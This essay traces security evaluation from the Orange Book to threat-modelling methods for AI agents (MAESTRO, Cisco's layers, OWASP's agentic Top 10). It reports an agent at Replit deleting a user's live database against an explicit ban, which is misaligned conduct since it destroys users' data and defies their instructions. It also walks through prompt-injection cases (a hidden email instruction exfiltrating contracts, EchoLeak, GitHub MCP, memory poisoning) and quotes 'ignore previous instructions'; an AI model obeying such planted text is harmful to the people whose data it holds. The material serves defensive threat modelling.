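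Schaefer was chief scientist at the evaluation centre and helped write the criteria. Some colleagues had wanted a more flexible scheme, and Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed letting developers pick the policies, mechanisms and assurances that suited an application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that procurement officers are experts in specifying purchases, not in comparing technical designs, so they need products ranked in a strict order. Schell won the argument, and the labels took their style from bond ratings.

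### From a list to a purchase

The Pentagon set up the centre in 1981 at the National Security Agency, and it later became the National Computer Security Center. It evaluated products free of charge. A team studied the design documents and source code, tested a working copy and wrote a public report. The product then went on the Evaluated Products List. Vendors could cite the list in advertisements, and procurement officers could cite it in specifications. From December 1985, all parts of the Defense Department had to use the criteria when they evaluated the technical security of systems for classified and other sensitive data. Officials still had to approve each installation of a listed product, because the rating did not take into account the installation's users, data or physical security.

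In July 1987, the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, issued by a federal committee on information security called the NTISSC, set a wider rule for executive agencies and their contractors. If several people used a system and were not all entitled to see all of its classified or sensitive data, the system had to provide C2 protection within five years. Officials called the drive "C2 by '92". An agency could grant itself an exception if it recorded in writing why compliance would be too costly, technically unsound or disruptive, and what it would do instead.

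Buyers did not always use the classes as Schell had expected. When the Air Force tried to specify a B2 system, a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 product on the list. Other customers asked for A1 where B1 would have been enough, because they wanted the best system available. At least one contract demanded A2, a class that was cut from the Orange Book before publication because nobody knew how to meet it. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director or most of its office heads to use any product on the list.

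### What vendors did

IBM had good reason to expect a C2 rating for RACF, because the draft had named it as an example of C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it C1 instead, and no other product ever received that class. Lipner remembers that people at the time blamed the object-reuse rule, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer blames the audit requirement, because IBM's customers wanted the option to turn off logging to improve performance. A competing product, ACF2, received a C2 rating at about the same time.

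Other disputes arose from the wording. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and thought that terms such as "named object" were clear, but the evaluators were often recent graduates who had only the text. Evaluators and vendors argued about the wording in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. In one entry from 1988, "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Formal interpretations took weeks, months or even years, and Schaefer writes that they always seemed to add requirements. People called this criteria creep. Evaluators also began to ask for detailed design documents at C2, though the criteria required little at that level. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

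By the end of 1990 the centre had completed only 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. It completed another 56 by 1998, half of them in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline had passed. Of the 76 evaluations, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above, though these figures include repeat evaluations of new versions. Lipner thinks the C2 policy worked, partly because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies could hardly buy anything else. Logging and individual access control are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them without the policy.

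The policy failed at the upper classes, which were supposed to be its main achievement. B1 had been nicknamed "training wheels" because vendors were expected to move on from it to B2 and beyond. But Digital cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of customers, and IBM gave its B2 version of Unix to a consulting company that Walker had founded. Commercial buyers did not want mandatory controls, and the controls were awkward even for the military. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with email at several classification levels, a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable. Designers had to exempt some "trusted" programs from the rules, which weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to provide.

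Lipner, who reviewed the criteria while working at Digital, concludes that they probably did more harm than good, because government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. Schaefer still defends the fixed classes and puts more of the blame on slow evaluations and a shortage of experienced people.

### Integrity, and products that kept changing

The classes were designed to guard against one danger, the disclosure of secrets. In 1987, David Clark of MIT, who had also co-written the end-to-end paper, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that the main concern for business data is integrity. Integrity means that the data is correct and that nobody can alter it improperly. They argued that classification levels cannot express the rules a business needs, and that integrity requires its own mechanisms.

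A bookkeeper who is allowed to edit the company's ledger could invent a payment to a friend. A C2 system would log the change, but even an A1 system would permit it, because the bookkeeper has the right to write to the file. The mandatory rules on labels may not prevent improper changes either, because they let a program write to files above its own level. Only the discretionary controls might stop an unclassified program from overwriting a Top Secret file.

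Clark and Wilson based their model on accounting practice. Users can change protected data only by running an approved program that keeps the books in balance, and the system stores a list of which user may run which program on which data. The company also divides tasks, so that the person who orders goods is not the one who approves the payment. Finally, someone checks that the records match what the company actually has. *Commercial Security*, which explains the model, gives the example of staff counting the goods in a warehouse and comparing the result with the stock list.

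In October 1987 the government's National Computer Security Center co-sponsored a meeting in response to the paper's criticism, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The centre later studied how to add integrity to the criteria, but never revised the classes.

A rating also applied to only one version of a product. Evaluations took so long that by the time one finished, the vendor was usually selling a version several maintenance releases newer, and some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete. The centre eventually created a programme for extending a rating to new releases without a full re-evaluation. It covered the lower classes, but during Schaefer's time there staff could not agree on how to apply it at B2 or above.

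### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Buyers rarely use a computer on its own, and a network of secure computers is not necessarily secure. Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates examined this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987). McCullough later worked through an example of the problem with Brackin, Foley and colleagues in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996).

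The example uses a property called deducibility security. A system has it if someone who sees only the public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives secret messages and can send any number of them at any time. It eventually sends a public "stop" signal, then reports publicly whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even. The report does not leak how many messages A received, because A could always have sent one more, so any number of inputs is consistent with either result. If the report is "odd", for example, A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it. Each system is secure by itself.

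An engineer now connects them so that A's secret messages go to B, B's go to A, and A's stop signal goes to B. Let m be the number of secret messages that pass between A and B before the signal, a the number that reach A from outside, and b the number that reach B from outside. A reports whether m + a is odd or even, and B does the same for m + b.

Suppose that m is 3. If no secret message arrives from outside, both systems report "odd". If one reaches A, A has handled four messages and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". Anyone who sees that the reports differ knows that a secret message came in. In general, the two counts add up to 2m + a + b, and since 2m is always even, the reports together reveal whether a + b is odd or even. The messages A sent hid how many it received, but B counts the same messages, so they cancel out when the reports are compared.

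The example is artificial and leaks very little, so it does not show how often real networks fail this way. But it proves that evaluators cannot infer a network's security from this property of its parts. Brackin and colleagues add that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) recommends as a policy for trusted systems. A restrictive system accepts any input at any time, and secret inputs have no effect on the part of its state that determines its public behaviour. B fails this test because its report changes if a secret message arrives immediately before the stop signal, when B has no chance to send another message in between.

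A system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive. Suppose two runs of a connected pair differ only in their secret inputs. The public parts of both systems start out the same in each run, and secret inputs do not change them. Whenever one system produces an output in the first run, it can produce an output with the same public content in the second. If that output goes to the other system, that system's public part reacts the same way in both runs. The public parts therefore match at every step, so an outsider cannot use them to tell the runs apart.

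Later researchers found other properties that still hold when systems are connected. One is separability, but it requires secret and public activity to be as independent as if they ran on two different machines, which is rarely practical. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference, a property close to the one in the example, still holds if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can return to it through the others. They also gave a method for connecting systems with feedback. The odd-and-even example depends on feedback too. If B sent its secret messages somewhere other than A, the unknown number of those messages would again conceal the inputs.

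The problem remains. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can each satisfy the condition that practical program-checking tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce, and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

### An interpretation for networks

The centre published its own answer in 1987, the Trusted Network Interpretation. It applied the classes to a whole network by treating it as a single system, with one security policy and one trusted core spread over many machines. Vendors could also have a component evaluated for use in a larger design, even if it provided only some security functions, such as mandatory access control or logging. Further ratings covered services neglected in the original classes, including message integrity and protection against denial of service.

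This approach avoided the composition problem where one designer controlled the whole network, but many networks join systems that different organisations have already approved. The interpretation warned of cascading in these networks. Suppose one computer holds Top Secret and Secret data, another holds Secret and Confidential data, and each is rated high enough for its own range. An attacker who defeats the first computer's protections can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it to the second, then defeat that computer's protections and relabel the file as Confidential. The connected pair has to keep Top Secret data from people with only a Confidential clearance, a wider gap than either rating was meant to cover.

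Schaefer and several colleagues had opposed publication because researchers knew much less about secure networks than about secure operating systems. Schaefer and others later published a counterexample to a network architecture that met the interpretation's A1 requirements.

### Common Criteria and the return of the menu

The centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria. By Lipner's account, 17 countries later carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

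The Common Criteria brought back something close to Claybrook's menu. A group of buyers can write a protection profile, which selects security functions and assurance requirements from a catalogue for one type of product, such as firewalls. A vendor then states how its product meets the profile, and a laboratory checks the claim. Buyers who care about integrity can ask for it, and a firewall no longer has to meet rules written for shared mainframes. The old classes survived as options. The National Security Agency rewrote C2 as the Controlled Access Protection Profile, keeping the Orange Book's name for the class.

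The Common Criteria gave up the simple ranking that Schell had wanted for procurement officers. Its assurance levels, from 1 to 7, indicate how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product's claims, but a buyer has to read the profile to find out what the claims were. Schaefer objects that even sophisticated buyers find it hard to compare many slightly different profiles. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a 2013 blog post by an invited speaker on the subject, is more mixed, saying that the Orange Book's fixed packages were well designed but worked poorly outside their original setting.

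More flexible categories did not make the evaluations more effective. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products resisted attacks no better than unevaluated ones. The member countries eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents had brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of features with a specific test for each. In early 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

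## MAESTRO and other layer models for AI agents

Evaluators applied the Orange Book to finished products, whereas threat modelling starts while designers can still change the system. A team describes what it is building, lists what could go wrong, decides what to do about it and checks whether it has done enough. Ken Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method for threat modelling AI agents. Huang, a consultant who co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, published it on the alliance's website on 6 February 2025. Like OSI, MAESTRO has seven layers.

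### STRIDE and its fixed roles

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed the classic method, STRIDE, at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name is a list of six kinds of threat. A team draws the system's components and the trust boundaries between them, then asks which of the six could occur at each boundary. For the office assistant, the answers might be:

- Spoofing: a stranger's mail pretends to come from a supplier.
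- Tampering: someone alters the assistant's saved notes.
- Repudiation: an employee denies having asked for a message, and no log can settle the matter.
- Information disclosure: a contract leaves the company.
- Denial of service: a flood of mail keeps the assistant too busy to work.
- Elevation of privilege: a stranger gets the use of an employee's access to files.

The contract theft fits STRIDE's categories of information disclosure and elevation of privilege, but the system is hard to diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that STRIDE works best when each component has a fixed role, while an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The office assistant processes mail, stores notes and sends messages as an employee would. A designer who draws it as an internal process will put it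 on the trusted side of the boundary, although text from a stranger may determine its next action.

Not every agent needs a layer model such as MAESTRO. Bishop Fox describes a travel assistant that only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. An ordinary program doing the same job would face much the same threats, so STRIDE is enough. That changes once the assistant reads replies from outside vendors and buys tickets.

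Huang reviewed STRIDE and five other threat-modelling methods, including PASTA, which starts from the attacker's aims and the damage to the business, and LINDDUN, which covers privacy. Huang found all six useful but incomplete in four areas. The first two are risks from autonomy, such as a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses, and attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data that makes a self-driving car misread stop signs. The other two are interactions between agents, which might collude to manipulate prices, and system-wide problems, such as untraceable decisions and tampered models from suppliers.

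These gaps show that the older methods need new entries, but they don't show a need for layers. Huang accepts that a team could extend STRIDE with AI-specific categories. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a platform that keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks on agents.

The better argument for a new method is that STRIDE diagrams miss part of how attacks travel. They show data moving from one component to another, but not that text in one flow can determine which flow comes next. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, observe that an agent's model selects at runtime which trust boundaries to cross, and that the text it reads can influence the selection.

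### The seven layers

Huang numbers the layers from the model upwards. The table gives one of the threats listed for each.

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat | Part of the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model at the agent's core | A hidden trigger makes the model behave maliciously | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document retrieval and other data handling | An attacker alters stored data | Saved notes and searchable company files |
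| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code | The program that assembles prompts and passes on tool requests |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, cloud services and networks | An intruder moves from one machine to others | Hosting |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | An attacker feeds false data to the monitoring system to hide an incident | Logs and alerts |
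| 6. Security and compliance | Controls and rules that apply to all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI agent that looks for threats | Permissions and company policy |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications, users, marketplaces and other agents | A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one | Staff and the supplier's scheduling agent |

Huang treats cross-layer threats separately. In the main example, an attacker breaks into an agent's container (layer 4), the software package that holds the agent's program and what it needs to run. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and the next update corrupts the model (layer 1) by training it on that data. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat: attacks through suppliers, movement from one layer to another, privilege escalation, leaks of one layer's data through another, and corrupted goals that spread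 between agents.

### The contract theft in six steps

MAESTRO also suits a system with one agent, despite the "multi-agent" in its name. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, part of a public playbook, advises keeping all seven layers for such a system. Huang's six steps apply to the office assistant roughly as follows.

1. The team divides the system into the seven layers. Most parts are easy to place, but the sending tool is not. The code that calls it belongs to the framework, the mail server is infrastructure, and the recipients are in the ecosystem.
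2. It goes through the threats listed for each layer. Prompt injection is in none of the seven lists. Huang mentions it later, as a danger to conversational agents that accept almost any input. The closest entries are tool misuse and goal manipulation, both in layer 7.
3. It looks for threats that cross layers. The stranger's mail comes from the ecosystem, the framework puts it into the prompt, the model generates a request, and the infrastructure delivers the contract. If the assistant saves a note about the mail, the hidden instruction may also survive in layer 2.
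4. It rates the likelihood and impact of each threat. Anyone can send the company an email, so the theft ranks high if the assistant can reach valuable files.
5. It plans mitigations. Huang recommends secure protocols between layers, monitoring of the whole system, adversarial training and several lines of defence. Secure protocols would not stop the theft, because the hidden line travels through a legitimate channel. Restricting the sending tool would help, but the team has to think of that itself under Huang's general advice to fit controls to each layer.
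6. It puts the mitigations in place, monitors the system and updates the threat model when something changes, for example when the company adds a tool.

The team finds the theft in the third step, and the layer lists help little with this. But they lead the team to check parts it might otherwise forget, such as saved notes and logs.

### How the layers differ from OSI's

Huang writes that each layer has its own purpose while "abstracting complexity from the layers above it". OSI's designers also aimed for this abstraction, which has a precise meaning in OSI. The network layer provides the transport layer with a defined service, delivering packets to an address, and the transport layer does not depend on how that is done.

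MAESTRO's order does not follow that pattern. Hosting is layer 4, but the model, databases and framework in layers 1 to 3 all run on it. Monitoring, layer 5, observes the other layers but provides no service that layer 6 builds on.

The layers of an agent also lack the interfaces that separate OSI layers. Each OSI layer reads only its own header, whereas the assistant's framework passes the company's instructions, yesterday's notes and the stranger's mail to the model as one stretch of text. Engineers could change one OSI layer without changing its neighbours, but they can't do this with an agent. A company that replaces its language model has to test every tool again, because the new model may respond to the same instructions with different requests.

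Leath and Huang scanned dozens of agent codebases and found that in most of them, text went from the user through the model to the tools with almost no checks in between. They conclude that agent frameworks merge several layers into a single zone of trust. MAESTRO's layers are therefore categories for analysis, and developers have to build any barriers between them. The layers can still give people a shared vocabulary and a way to divide up work, as OSI's layer numbers do.

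Layer 6, security and compliance, causes a different problem. Huang draws it as a vertical layer that cuts across the others, which is reasonable because permissions matter in all of them. But Huang also assumes that the company uses AI agents as security tools, and all seven threats listed for the layer concern those agents. The list therefore omits weaknesses in ordinary passwords and permissions. By contrast, the newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that nearly every risk from agents could also become a compliance failure. On that reading, layer 6 contains almost every threat and no longer helps to sort them. ISO handled the same overlap in 1989 with a table showing which OSI layers could provide each security service, and Huang's article has no equivalent.

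The placement of tool misuse and goal manipulation in layer 7, which Huang describes as the marketplace where agents meet applications and users, is also debatable. The harm from a misused tool appears there, when the contract reaches a stranger. However, the model and the framework produced the request, and the tool's permissions are the most useful place to block it.

### One threat in several layers

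Huang and later users of MAESTRO have since moved these threats between layers. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, April 2025) analyses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. *MAESTRO Layers*, another part of the playbook, sorts fourteen of the fifteen threats on an OWASP list into the seven layers. The placements differ considerably.

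| Threat | Huang's original | Later placements |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text in a message | Not in the layer lists | Huang and Habler: layers 1, 2 and 3, as separate threats. Leath and Huang: layer 1. Bishop Fox: layer 7 |
| Tool misuse | Layer 7 | *MAESTRO Layers*: layer 3. Bishop Fox: layers 4 and 7 |
| Goal manipulation | Layer 7 | *MAESTRO Layers*: layer 3 and cross-layer |
| Impersonation of an agent | Layer 7 | Huang and Habler: layer 3 |
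| Excessive permissions | Cross-layer, as privilege escalation | Bishop Fox and *MAESTRO Layers*: layers 4 and 6 |

Some of the differences come from the systems under study. Huang and Habler assign the A2A protocol mainly to layer 3, so they also place there the threat of an agent abusing the protocol to impersonate another. But many threats have several causes. *Threat Taxonomy*, the playbook's list of threats, adds twelve that it identifies as missing from OWASP's list, and it assigns eleven of them to two or three layers. For example, the operator of an outside tool can change the tool's description after a company has approved it, causing the model to use the tool differently. The playbook lists this threat under both the frameworks and ecosystem layers.

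This matters to a company that assigns work by layer. Suppose it buys its model from a supplier and has separate teams for the agent's software, the servers and business partners. If an analyst files the contract theft under layer 1, the report goes to the model supplier, who may be unable to fix it. Under layer 3, the software team might add a check before each message. Under layer 4, the server team might narrow the mail account's permissions, and under layer 7, the partner team might warn suppliers about suspicious mail. Each team could finish its task while nobody decides whether a person should approve attachments sent to unknown addresses.

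Layer labels can also distort a count of risks. Huang and Habler rate malicious message content as a high risk three times, as an attack on the model, on the data and on the protocol. A manager who adds up the high risks would count the same malicious content three times.

One solution is a written rule for assigning threats to layers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, assigns a threat to layer 1 only if the threat depends on the model's behaviour. A change to a tool's description goes to layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on the object affected. This makes the labels consistent within the analysis, but another team may choose a different rule. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) classes prompt injection as a cross-layer threat because a browsing agent takes in untrusted text at nearly every step. It recommends treating the layers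 as an interdependent stack. For the office assistant, that would mean putting one person in charge of the whole route from incoming mail to outgoing message, with help from every team along it.

### Cisco's two extra network layers

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Cisco, proposes layers much closer to OSI's. It treats HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, as layer 7 and adds two layers above it for conversations between agents.

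Layer 8 standardises the form of a message. It specifies the sender and receiver, the purpose (such as a request, a refusal or a piece of information) and the order messages should follow. Fleming and colleagues think that existing protocols, including A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, already do most of this.

Layer 9 would standardise the meaning of messages between agents. Two agents first agree on a shared context, a formal list of the concepts and details that their task requires. For a flight booking, the context might require a date and the departure and arrival airport codes. If a user asks for a flight to New York next Tuesday, the layer 9 software can fill in the date, but the destination is ambiguous. It sends the other agent a structured query and receives a choice of three airports, so neither model has to guess or discuss the question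 in ordinary language. The receiving software checks every later message against the shared context.

These layers pass an important part of the OSI test, because layer 9 uses layer 8 to send its messages, layer 8 uses HTTP, and each has a counterpart at the other end. But like OSI's protocols, layer 9 works only if the other agent runs it too, and somebody has to write the contexts for each industry. An earlier agent language, FIPA-ACL, let a sender name the vocabulary it was using but gave agents no way to agree on one. Fleming and colleagues attribute its failure partly to this lack of negotiation and partly to its complicated formal vocabularies.

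A shared context does not prevent prompt injection. In an example from Fleming and colleagues, a retailer's agent sends a wholesaler's agent a message with a field for what it will do if demand rises. An attacker fills that field with "increase order by 10 units" and adds an instruction to send the full inventory list to an outside address. The message passes layer 8 because it has the right form, and layer 9 because the field contains text, as the context requires. Fleming and colleagues call detecting such messages an unsolved problem. For now, they recommend limiting which agents may use which concepts, and how often.

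Layer 9 also creates new targets for attackers. An attacker who publishes a false context for payments could swap the definitions of sender and receiver and make agents pay the wrong party. Fleming and colleagues therefore want trusted authorities to sign each context, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites.

The proposal covers only communication between agents, just as ISO's security architecture covered only communication between systems. It would not affect the contract theft, because that instruction arrives by ordinary email. It assigns no layer to saved notes, hosting or monitoring. Even the injected inventory instruction does its damage inside the receiving agent's model, above layer 9.

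Layer models can describe the same protocol quite differently. Huang and Habler place A2A mainly in layer 3, while Fleming and colleagues place it in layer 8. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, gives A2A three layers of its own, for connection, message structure and shared meaning. Fleming and colleagues would dispute the shared-meaning layer, because they argue that A2A cannot make two agents agree on what a message means.

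### From seven layers to ten

The Cloud Security Alliance has since changed its model. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jim Reavis, wrote in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* that agentic AI is "not simply another layer of technology". The term "control plane" comes from networking, where the control plane decides where traffic goes and the data plane carries it. For agents, it means a central system, separate from the agents, that governs what they may do.

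The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), released on 22 June, presents a reference architecture with ten layers in three domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. It aligns the architecture with other documents, including the alliance's own list of controls and OWASP's top ten risks for agents. The alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review on the same day. Its ten layers match those of the architecture. It has several cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity instead of one vertical layer for security and compliance. Together, these cross-cutting layers enforce a "Trust Control Plane".

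In the office, a control plane could check the assistant's identity and permissions before each tool call and record the result, much like the reference monitor behind the Orange Book. But it has the same weakness as a simple permission check. The assistant is allowed to search for contracts and send mail, so a control plane that checks each call separately would approve the theft. To stop it, the control plane would have to detect that a stranger's text had influenced the request, or apply a stricter rule to attachments.

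The new numbering makes extra work for teams that already use MAESTRO. Layer 7 used to be the top layer, the agent ecosystem, but in the new architecture it belongs to the domain of agency, environment and execution. A company that labelled last year's findings by layer number will have to record which version it used or reclassify them.

### Who uses MAESTRO, and what they object to

MAESTRO spread quickly among people who write about agent security. OWASP published its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) eleven weeks after Huang's article, and the playbook quoted above is based on that guide and uses MAESTRO as its framework. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, promotes MAESTRO as a way to cover risks that STRIDE misses, but says the older methods are still useful. Researchers have applied it to browsing agents, network monitoring and payments.

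Some of this uptake is Huang's own work. Huang co-wrote the A2A analysis and the article with Leath, and is a core contributor to OWASP's list of risks for language models. The reviewer at Resilient Cyber calls Huang a friend.

A citation also doesn't oblige anyone to use the method. *Overview*, the playbook's introduction, matches MAESTRO to the EU's AI Act, ISO standards and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but warns that MAESTRO is not a compliance framework. These matches are also loose. NIST's framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a governance platform for agents, uses MAESTRO to carry out the Map function, whereas the playbook spreads its steps over all four.

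OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension to STRIDE but does not follow it. Its contributors worried that methodologies "can impose cognitive barriers" for newcomers. They also wanted to cover only threats specific to agents, whereas MAESTRO includes older threats to software and machine learning as well. They let organisations choose a method that suits them.

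Resilient Cyber anticipates a related complaint, that security people already have too many frameworks, and answers with Huang's list of gaps. This is only partly convincing, since a team could fill the gaps with an extended STRIDE. Bishop Fox recommends using both MAESTRO and STRIDE. MAESTRO helps a team examine the parts of an agent in detail, but does not by itself show who might attack or where the trust boundaries are. In Bishop Fox's travel example, the assistant can write to the approvals database. This counts as excessive permissions at layer 4 in MAESTRO and as tampering in STRIDE. The combined diagram also shows that an airline's AI system might try to exploit this access.

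Leath and Huang concede that most of the security teams Leath has worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their old scanners. In response, they offer TITO, a free program that examines an agent's code and labels the threats it finds with MAESTRO layers. They tested it on a representative assistant that could run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. It traced a route from a user's message through the model to the tools with no permission check, so anyone who could inject a prompt could run commands on the server.

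Leath and Huang credit MAESTRO with revealing this route, which they describe as running from layer 1 through layer 3 to layer 4. The layer labels probably explain only part of the result. TITO found the route by following data through the code, and it had to treat a model's output as a possible carrier of an attacker's instructions, but neither step requires seven layers. Developers can also run TITO on every proposed change to see which new threats the change would introduce, and they could still do this if the labels came from another taxonomy.

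TITO reads source code, so it mainly covers layers 1 to 3. Leath and Huang plan to add information from running systems to cover layers 4 to 7. Until then, a scan of the office assistant could show that the model's output reaches the sending tool unchecked, but it could not show whether the company's mail server holds attachments sent to unknown addresses for approval.

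## The OWASP lists of top risks

OWASP, the volunteer foundation that built a threat-modelling guide around MAESTRO, is much better known for its ranked lists of ten risks. A developer can read one in a minute, while applying a layer model takes much more effort. OWASP now publishes one list for applications that use language models and another for AI agents, both in the same format as a much older list for websites.

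### How an awareness list became a payment rule

OWASP first published its Top 10 for web applications in 2003 and revises it every few years as attacks change, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*. The entries are broad types of flaw, such as injection and broken authentication. In the 2021 edition, OWASP called the list primarily an awareness document and only a bare minimum for anyone who wanted a coding or testing standard.

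By then the payment card industry had long been using the OWASP list as a standard. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). They enforce it through contracts with banks, which pass the duty on to shops. Under Requirement 6.5 of the 2006 version, businesses had to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's and prevent ten kinds of flaw, which were the ten entries of OWASP's 2004 list in the same order. An online shop could therefore fail an assessment over a category that OWASP's volunteers had chosen.

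The 2008 version added that businesses had to use the current edition of OWASP's guide. This kept the requirement up to date, but let a volunteer project change the contractual duties of shops around the world. From 2010 the standard named OWASP's guide as one example of good practice, alongside lists from other organisations.

### Ten categories for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The project leaders' launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), credits hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments on drafts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) puts the number of security researchers involved at over 100. The expert board that reviewed the text included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who both co-wrote the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, as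 well as staff from Microsoft, AWS and the Alan Turing Institute. Vassilev's review does not commit NIST to the list.

The launch post names an incident for six of the ten categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Incident in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
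| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks or misuses access it has inherited | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin or other agent changes its behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
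| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are "not theoretical", which is true in that the attacks worked. But four of the six incidents were demonstrations by security researchers: EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, and the attacks on GitHub's MCP server, AutoGPT and Gemini. A real intruder put an instruction to delete users' files into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, but Amazon reported that a formatting error kept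 it from running. Only the Replit incident did serious damage. A coding agent deleted a user's live database while the user had forbidden any changes.

The examples also show how much the categories overlap. The Amazon Q intruder tampered with a product before its users installed it, which is a textbook supply chain attack, yet the post lists it as tool misuse. The post's supply chain example, the GitHub exploit, worked by prompt injection. Researchers planted instructions in a public bug report, and an agent that read it copied data out of private projects. The contract theft from the office assistant would fit at least three categories, because the hidden line hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), the assistant misuses its sending tool (ASI02), and the stranger gets to use an employee's access (ASI03).

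OWASP recommends "least agency" for all ten risks. This principle extends least privilege from what an agent may access to how much it may do on its own.

### Who uses the agent list

Much of the adoption that Sotiropoulos and colleagues report is of OWASP's earlier guides for agents, because the Top 10 came out that day. They write that Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures cites OWASP's guide to threats and mitigations, NVIDIA's security framework for agents refers heavily to the threat-modelling guide, and AWS refers to or embeds the threats guide. The evidence for the NVIDIA and AWS claims is OWASP's own statement.

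Microsoft uses the Top 10 as a compliance checklist. Its page *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, last updated in March 2026, has the heading "Compliance Mapping". It matches each of the ten categories to a component of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and marks all ten "Covered". OWASP's web list came to be used as a checklist in the same way, except that here Microsoft is assessing its own product. An Orange Book rating, by contrast, required a government team to test the system.

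"Covered" means the toolkit has some defence for each category, though that defence may not be enough. In Microsoft's sample code for goal hijacking, an agent with a read-only policy tries to delete a production database, and the toolkit blocks it. But the contract theft involves only actions the office assistant is allowed to take. The toolkit can require human approval for risky actions, but the company has to decide which actions those are. Another component looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword. Microsoft advises combining the toolkit with other defences.

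FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a page in its AI governance framework called *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which links to only six of the ten categories. The four it leaves out include tool misuse and privilege abuse, so a bank that worked only from those links would miss two of the categories that fit the contract theft. The security vendor PointGuard AI claims, in a publication with the same title, that procurement, audit and incident response teams are adopting the list as their default reference. PointGuard AI also sells a product that produces "audit-grade evidence" for each category.

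### Ranking risks with incidents

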